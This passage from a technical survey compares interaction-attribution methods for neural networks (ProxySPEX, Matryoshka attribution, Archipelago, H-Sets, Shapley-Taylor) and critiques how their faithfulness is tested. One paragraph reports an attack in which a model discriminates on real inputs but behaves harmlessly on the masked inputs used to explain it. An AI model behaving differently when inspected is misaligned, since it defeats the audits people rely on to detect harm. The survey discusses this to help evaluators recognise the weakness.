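Attribution graphs use a similar approximation. They connect learned features in successive layers, and each edge is a first-order estimate of one feature's effect on another, according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026). An edge joins two features, but it isn't an interaction score. If $g$ and $v$ both feed a third feature through the gate above, the graph shows two separate edges, with weights of 2 and 1. It doesn't show that each feature has no effect without the other.

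### ProxySPEX on attention heads

ProxySPEX fits decision trees to a model's outputs under masking and extracts interactions from the trees. It can handle more attention heads than could be tested in every combination. Butler and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history. They zeroed heads within three layers at a time, 96 heads in total, and used the model's accuracy on a set of training questions as the output.

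They then divided the total of the squared Fourier coefficients into single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers:

| Layers | Single heads | Within a layer | Across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the early layers as mostly linear, meaning their attention heads contribute independently.

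The share for single heads overstates how much of the behaviour involves no interaction. The product of two heads has Fourier coefficients of equal size for each head and for the pair, so two thirds of its total counts as single heads, although neither head has any effect without the other. A backup pair's total is split the same way. The rise in the interaction share from 20% to 49% is therefore more informative than either number. The experiment masks only three neighbouring layers at a time, so it can't detect interactions between distant layers.

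Butler and colleagues tested the scores by using them to choose which heads to delete, keeping 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads. The pruned models were more accurate on new questions than models pruned with first-order scores from the lasso or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Their poster shows gains of 1 to 11 percentage points without stating which method they are measured against. Some pruned models were also more accurate than the full model on this task. This is good evidence that the interactions help predict what happens when many heads are missing, but it comes from one model and one subject.

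### Matryoshka attribution: scores learned jointly

A method can take other parts into account without scoring pairs. *Matryoshka Attribution*, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, released in September 2026, learns one score per part by masking many parts at once. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of parts to keep.
2. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$, with higher values for parts with higher scores.
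3. Blend each part's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, according to its mask value.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

The random budgets help with both worked examples. The mask values all start equal. The gate opens only when they exceed 2/3, so $g$ and $v$ get credit in the steps with large budgets. The backup neurons get credit when the values are below 1/2, because the output isn't yet at its maximum. Both pairs can rank highly, whereas removing one neuron at a time would miss the backup neurons, and taking the gradient with the gate closed would miss $g$ and $v$.

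The result is still one score per part, so it doesn't show that the second backup neuron is redundant once the first is present, or that $v$ is useless without $g$. The scores also describe a whole task rather than a single prompt.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on attention heads, blocks of neurons and the connections between them in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Applied to connections, it scored 5.6 on the hidden test set of a public benchmark, while the next best entry scored 1.95. It also had the highest score on the benchmark's main measure when they tested it on single neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in Llama.

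That measure averages the preference for the right answer as the number of parts grows, on a scale where the full model scores 1. A score of 5.6 means that this preference is far stronger in the reduced networks than in the full model, presumably because they leave out parts that work against the right answer, such as the heads that promote the wrong name. The measure therefore rewards finding a network that does the task well, even if it doesn't show how the full model does it. Arora and colleagues recognise that the scale has no upper limit and add a second measure, which counts right answers and gives more weight to small networks. On this second measure, their method beat Integrated Gradients for some kinds of parts and scored slightly lower for others.

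The learned rankings disagreed with those from the weaker gradient methods mainly about blocks of neurons, and much less about attention heads. This fits Zhang and Wang's measurements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where attribution patching was off by 46% for the outputs of such blocks and by 5% for heads.

### Integrated Hessians, Shapley-Taylor and Archipelago on internal parts

Zhang and Wang tested Integrated Hessians on attention heads, using it to correct estimates of single heads' effects rather than to score pairs. On the name task in GPT-2, its error for the top five heads was 10%, compared with 18% for attribution patching and 3% for their own five-step correction. It was less accurate than their method on all nine tasks. They attribute this to Integrated Hessians giving the quadratic term a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

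That explanation seems to leave out the first-order part of the diagonal entry. For one neuron that goes from 0 to $a$, with output $ca+\tfrac12Ha^2$, the second-order part is $\tfrac14Ha^2$, and the first-order part is $ca+\tfrac14Ha^2$ because it averages the gradient along the path. The two parts sum to the exact effect, as completeness requires. The test therefore probably understates how well Integrated Hessians recovers single effects, and it provides no evidence about the method's pair scores.

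The evidence for the Shapley-Taylor index in the earlier sections concerns input features. Aghilar and colleagues had every output needed to compute the index exactly for their ten attention heads, but calculated it only for tabular features. Butler and colleagues could have converted their Fourier coefficients for heads into Shapley-Taylor scores, but they report shares of the total and pruning accuracy.

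Archipelago's scoring rule is already used on attention heads under another name. Restoring a head in a run on the contrasting prompt matches what ArchAttribute does to a group of features, and removing the head from the original run matches the method that Tsang and colleagues call Difference. The two scores can differ widely, and were 2.58 and 0.29 for one head in the experiments on GPT-2. Those experiments don't test ArchDetect, the step that finds the groups.

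All the same algebra applies to model components, but ArchDetect's assumption that large interactions don't depend on a mixture of present and masked parts is less safe for them. Some backup heads respond when the name movers are masked and everything else is intact, which is such a mixture. If two name movers can each compensate for the loss of the other, a backup head may affect the output only once both are masked.

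The other obstacle is the amount of computation. ArchDetect would need 20,882 model calls for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about a million for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 200 billion for that model's 458,752 neurons. Screening the neurons first by removing them one at a time would leave fewer to test, but it would also discard both neurons in any pair that back each other up perfectly, because removing either one alone has no effect.

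## 2020 to 2026: how faithfulness is tested, and what the tests on language and vision models found

Nobody has a list of the interactions a trained network uses, so researchers can't check directly whether an explanation is faithful. They rely on indirect tests, which measure different things and can rank the same methods differently.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
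|---|---|---|
| Known interactions | The method finds the kinds of interaction that the researchers built in | Other kinds that occur in real models |
| Removing or adding the top-ranked features | Those features matter to the output | Whether they matter together or separately |
| Predicting outputs for new masked inputs | The scores describe the model under that kind of masking | Behaviour under other kinds of masking |
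| Agreement with human labels | The explanation looks right to people | Whether the model works as people expect |

Tests with known interactions have a right answer, but that answer depends on which functions the researchers choose. Tsang and colleagues, for example, chose functions that suited ArchDetect's two contexts.

In a removal test, researchers delete features from the input, starting with the highest-ranked, and measure how fast the output falls. In an insertion test, they add features to the baseline in the same order and measure how fast it rises. Neither test separates interactions from main effects, so the developers of Integrated Hessians removed interactions from the training labels rather than the inputs. Kang and colleagues instead measured how well scores from SPEX, Faith-Shap and the Shapley-Taylor index predicted the outputs for masked inputs.

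Randomising a network's weights is a more basic check, also used in the Integrated Hessians paper. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient. Completeness is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always attributed the whole change in output to the first word would satisfy it.

### How the choice of test can decide the winner

Suppose a model's output depends on three groups of words, A, B and C, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked:

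$$f=2B+\max(3A,\,2C)$$

ArchAttribute scores a group by adding it to a masked input, and Difference scores it by removing it from the full input.

| Group | ArchAttribute | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

ArchAttribute ranks A first and Difference ranks B first, and each method scores better on the test that matches its own definition of importance. In an insertion test, adding A raises the output by 3 and adding B raises it by 2, which favors ArchAttribute. In a removal test, removing A lowers the output by 1 and removing B lowers it by 2, which favors Difference.

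Tests that score attributions by how well they predict masked outputs have the same problem. In the cross-term model from earlier, $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, the Shapley-Taylor index does better when each test input contains one feature, and Faith-Shap does better when each contains two.

Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that popular measures of faithfulness agree only weakly on first-order methods, and that the method scoring highest on one measure often scores lowest on another. They recommend using several different measures and reporting where those measures disagree.

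### Faithful and plausible explanations

Tsai and colleagues compared four methods on a review whose writer was "completely blown away" by the film *Satya*. The Shapley-Taylor index, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap all gave the highest pair score to "blown" and "away", while Integrated Hessians gave it to two punctuation marks.

Most readers would trust "blown away" more, but that is a judgement about plausibility. The network may have used the punctuation in a way that no person would, or the high score may be an artefact of the baseline. Reading the explanation can't settle this, so a better test would be to change the punctuation in several versions of the review.

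The same problem affects tests based on human labels, such as those used to evaluate ArchAttribute in 2020. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation will highlight the water and score badly against an annotator's outline of the boat.

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives a fairer test. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers add a word that reveals the label, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. To test an interaction method, researchers could plant two words that reveal the label only when they occur together.

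### Baselines and unnatural inputs

An unsuitable baseline can create an interaction. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, show a photograph that an image classifier recognised as a skunk. Replacing either of two pixels with the black baseline value changed the prediction to a mouse, but replacing both left it as a skunk. They suspect that a single black pixel looked like an eye.

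If "skunk" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the discrete derivative of the two pixels is $1-0-0+1=2$, the largest possible value. The eye appeared only because of the replacement pixel, so a baseline close to the colour of the fur would probably have shown no interaction.

A black baseline can also hide effects. In images of handwritten digits on a black background, masking a background pixel changes nothing, so that pixel's score is always zero. Singhvi and colleagues used the average colour as the baseline instead.

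Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline reversed the sign of most features' Integrated Gradients scores. Neither set of scores is necessarily wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

Masked inputs that look unlike the training data affect the faithfulness tests as well as the attribution scores. When the output falls after features are removed, those features may have mattered, or the output may have fallen because the masked input is unlike the training data. Retraining the model on masked inputs avoids this problem but tests a different model. Filling the gaps with realistic content relies on a second model, which may be wrong.

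A dishonest developer could exploit this weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on SHAP and a similar method. In the attack, a model discriminates on real inputs but behaves harmlessly on the artificial inputs used to explain it. Interaction methods that rely on masking are presumably vulnerable to the same attack.

### Networks that had learned a known grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema compared Archipelago, the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index, Integrated Hessians and several simpler methods on networks whose task had a known rule. They trained small networks to tell well-formed strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones, and required perfect accuracy on training and test data. A network that makes no mistakes has probably learned the rule, although it may apply the rule in an unexpected way.

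In the simplest language, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. Another language required correctly nested brackets of two types. For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked all the others by interaction score and recorded how high its true partner ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random scores, the partner's rank would average about 0.5.

They also varied the baseline, using zero vectors, fixed replacement symbols, and symbols drawn from well-formed or corrupted strings. This choice can change the score even in the simplest language, where a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical. Suppose a string begins with "aa" and masking replaces each symbol with the same blank. The two blanks are also identical, so the network may accept the masked string. ArchAttribute would then give the pair $1-1=0$, although that pair alone determines whether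 the string is well-formed. If the replacements come from a corrupted string that begins with "bc", the network rejects the masked string and the pair gets $1-0=1$.

Results varied widely across combinations of method and baseline. Some recovered the rules, but success on these small languages did not reliably carry over to a larger language model that judged whether English sentences were grammatical. A method's score on a synthetic benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a real model.

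Independent comparisons like this one are rare. The 2025 and 2026 tests of SPEX, ProxySPEX, the metagame and H-Sets all came from the developers of those methods. There appears to be no independent comparison from either year that covers the Shapley-Taylor index, Integrated Hessians and Archipelago together.

### Features chosen in advance

A method can only find interactions among the features it starts with. For photographs, Tsang and colleagues used an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels into segments, because testing every pair of pixels would take too many model calls. If a bird's eye and beak fall in the same segment, Archipelago treats them as one feature and can't detect an interaction between them. If a classifier reacts to a thin stripe that crosses two segments, both entire segments get credit.

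The choice of features also matters for text. Singhvi and colleagues found that in a multilingual model, pieces of the same word interacted less than neighbouring pieces in general, possibly because the rest of a word makes each piece predictable. An analyst who used whole words as features would not see this.

### H-Sets: groups of interacting pixels

H-Sets, which Mehrotra and colleagues released in April 2026, looks for interactions between individual pixels. It has five steps:

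1. A separate network, Segment Anything, divides the photograph into regions.
2. In a region, H-Sets starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score.
3. It calculates the second derivatives that link this pixel to the others and adds every pixel whose value exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.
4. It repeats this from the strongest of the new pixels until the group has up to 2,000 members, or 3,000 for photographs of birds.
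5. It builds five such groups and gives each one a score.

The threshold in the third step excludes negative second derivatives, however large. H-Sets can therefore miss pixels that are redundant with each other, such as those of two eyes when either eye is enough to identify an animal.

To score a group $I$, H-Sets draws random subsets $T$ of it and measures how strongly the output responds to them along the line from the baseline to the input:

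$$a(I)\approx\sum_{T\subseteq I}\int_0^1\big|\nabla f(x'+\alpha h)\cdot\hat h_T\big|\,d\alpha$$

Here $h=x-x'$, and $\hat h_T$ is the part of $h$ that belongs to $T$, scaled to length 1.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe this as a sum based on Harsanyi dividends, the Möbius coefficients from earlier, but the formula lacks the alternating signs that remove the effects of smaller sets. For $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, the three non-empty subsets contribute 1, 1 and $\sqrt2$. The group's score is 3.41, although its features don't interact and the output rises by only 2. This also violates the version of completeness they claim, under which the scores can't exceed the change in output. The absolute value hides whether a group supports the predicted class or counts against it.

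#### Faithfulness results

Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on four image classifiers, with 1,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The table extends the removal results quoted in the Archipelago section, and higher numbers are better. The test replaces pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours, which looks more natural than black patches. MoXI builds a group by repeatedly adding the patch that most increases the classifier's confidence. DeepLift, a first-order method, compares each neuron's activation with its value on a baseline.

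| Photographs and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
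| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beat Archipelago and MoXI in all eight cases, but DeepLift clearly beat H-Sets on two of the ImageNet networks. The DeepLift results appear only in the appendix.

A first-order method can score best because the test uses only a ranking of pixels. It measures whether the top pixels matter, not whether the pixels in a group interact. The results for two other methods, CAFO and CASO, are consistent with this. CASO differs from CAFO mainly by adding second derivatives, yet their published scores are identical in all eight cases.

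H-Sets uses Integrated Gradients to pick its starting pixels, and much of its advantage on birds also comes from this choice. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels instead, the scores on birds fell to between 0.49 and 0.57, below those of Integrated Gradients on three of the four networks. Changing the threshold for second derivatives from 0.1 to 0.8 barely affected the results. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the test is not very sensitive to the strength of the interactions.

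The second measure was the correlation between the scores of random sets of pixels and the change in output after masking them. Every method scored close to zero, with H-Sets ranging from 0.01 to 0.25. Archipelago matched or beat H-Sets in three of eight cases, although Mehrotra and colleagues write that H-Sets consistently outperformed the others. The values are so low and variable that the measure hardly separates the methods.

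#### Sparsity and running time

The other main result is that H-Sets produces sparser explanations, which concentrate the scores on fewer pixels. The measure of sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have the same score and close to 1 if a few pixels have the whole total. On ImageNet, the index was 0.94 to 0.98 for H-Sets, 0.90 to 0.91 for Archipelago and 0.60 to 0.81 for Integrated Gradients.

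The sparsity scores mainly reflect the size limit, which the user chooses. A photograph of the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and five groups of 2,000 cover at most 10,000 of them. If those 10,000 had equal scores and the rest had scores of zero, the Gini index would be 0.93. The same calculation for limits of 250, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 gives 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.83. Mehrotra and colleagues measured the same values, except for 0.85 at the limit of 5,000.

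H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per photograph, compared with 6 to 14 for Archipelago and less than 0.3 for Integrated Gradients. Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet adapted H-Sets to vision transformers.

They also ran a shortcut test, using a classifier trained on images of digits with a telltale patch. H-Sets highlighted the patch, so the division into regions did not force it to highlight the digit. But the patch might give away the answer by itself, and then a method could find it without detecting an interaction.

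### Syntax, idioms and distance in language models

Once researchers trust a score, they can use it to study a model. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) used the Shapley-Taylor index to examine which words language models combine. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in missing words, on English Wikipedia passages of up to 20 tokens.

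Both models output a probability for every token in their vocabulary. Singhvi and colleagues calculated the interaction between two input tokens for each output, then divided the length of the resulting vector by the length of the output vector for the intact text. The result is never negative, so it measures how strongly two tokens interact but not whether they reinforce or repeat each other.

Tokens interacted less when they were further apart and when they were further from the token the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs of tokens that matched on both distances when they looked at syntax and idioms.

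Syntactic distance was measured as the number of grammatical links between two words. An adjective and the noun it describes are one link apart. In GPT-2, words with fewer links between them interacted more, with correlations between $-0.05$ and $-0.09$. All 15 statistically significant correlations were negative. In BERT, five were negative and five positive, from $-0.09$ to $0.04$.

The GPT-2 correlation of $-0.09$ accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks, although the paper's introduction calls it "a strong correlation". The consistent sign suggests the effect is real, but syntax explains very little about which tokens interact.

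The finding also reversed between versions of the study. In the 2024 version, which used passages of up to 50 tokens and approximated the scores differently, Singhvi and colleagues found that BERT's interactions followed syntax more closely than GPT-2's. An earlier abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, reported the same. The result therefore seems to depend on the length of the text or the method of estimation.

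The result for idioms is more convincing. In both models, tokens from the same fixed expression interacted more than other token pairs at the same distances. The effect was stronger for expressions such as "close call", whose meaning doesn't follow from its words, than for ones such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings. Both kinds consist of words that often occur together, so frequency alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

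In a speech recognition model, Singhvi and colleagues found stronger interactions around consonant-vowel boundaries than around boundaries between two consonants. This fits with how neighbouring consonants change a vowel's sound.

These results can't also test the Shapley-Taylor index. If the scores had shown no link to syntax, the reason could have been that the model ignored syntax or that the scores missed how the model used it. The models are also small and date from 2018 to 2020, so the results may not apply to current ones.

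### Choosing the output of a generative model

A language model generates its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one could explain several different outputs. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An explanation of why the model wrote "noir" next may give most of the credit to the French words before it, while an explanation of which part of the prompt led to "noir" would point to "black".

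Nguyen measured the difference with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, an open language model, using 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the user's question 25%. Someone who ignored this could wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Holding the generated words fixed and scoring only the prompt changed about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

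Holding the generated words fixed also prevents interaction methods from scoring any pair that includes one of them. An interaction between "black" and "chien", for example, could then appear only as part of the score for "black".

The scale of the output matters too. Nguyen explained the same tokens using their raw scores, their probabilities and the logarithms of their probabilities. The rankings of prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. With interactions, a change of scale can even reverse the sign. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.1 with two words masked, 0.3 with either one present and 0.6 with both. The discrete derivatives are

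$$0.6-0.3-0.3+0.1=0.1,\qquad \ln0.6-2\ln0.3+\ln0.1\approx-0.41$$

The words reinforce each other on the probability scale but are partly redundant on the logarithmic scale. Singhvi and colleagues used probabilities, so some of the interactions they found may come from the conversion to probabilities.

To explain a whole answer, researchers usually add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This also adds up the tokens' interaction scores, so two prompt words can appear not to interact if their interaction is positive for one token and negative for another. Explaining a property of the answer, such as whether it is harmful, requires a rule or a second model that turns text into a number. Any interactions in that model become part of the scores.

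OLMoE adds another complication because it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, and the choice of experts can change abruptly as Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by a median of 47%, which fell to 17% when Nguyen held the choice of experts fixed. Integrated Hessians follows the same path and also needs second derivatives, so it would probably have similar trouble, but Nguyen did not test it.

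Despite these errors, the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the explained tokens in a removal test and 78% in an insertion test. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to performance on either test.

Nguyen concludes that a test must match what the scores measure. It should change only the features that can receive a score, and it should hold the same things fixed and measure the same output as the attribution method. When the scores explain a whole answer, the test should change the prompt and measure how probable the original answer remains, because letting the model write a new answer would test something else.
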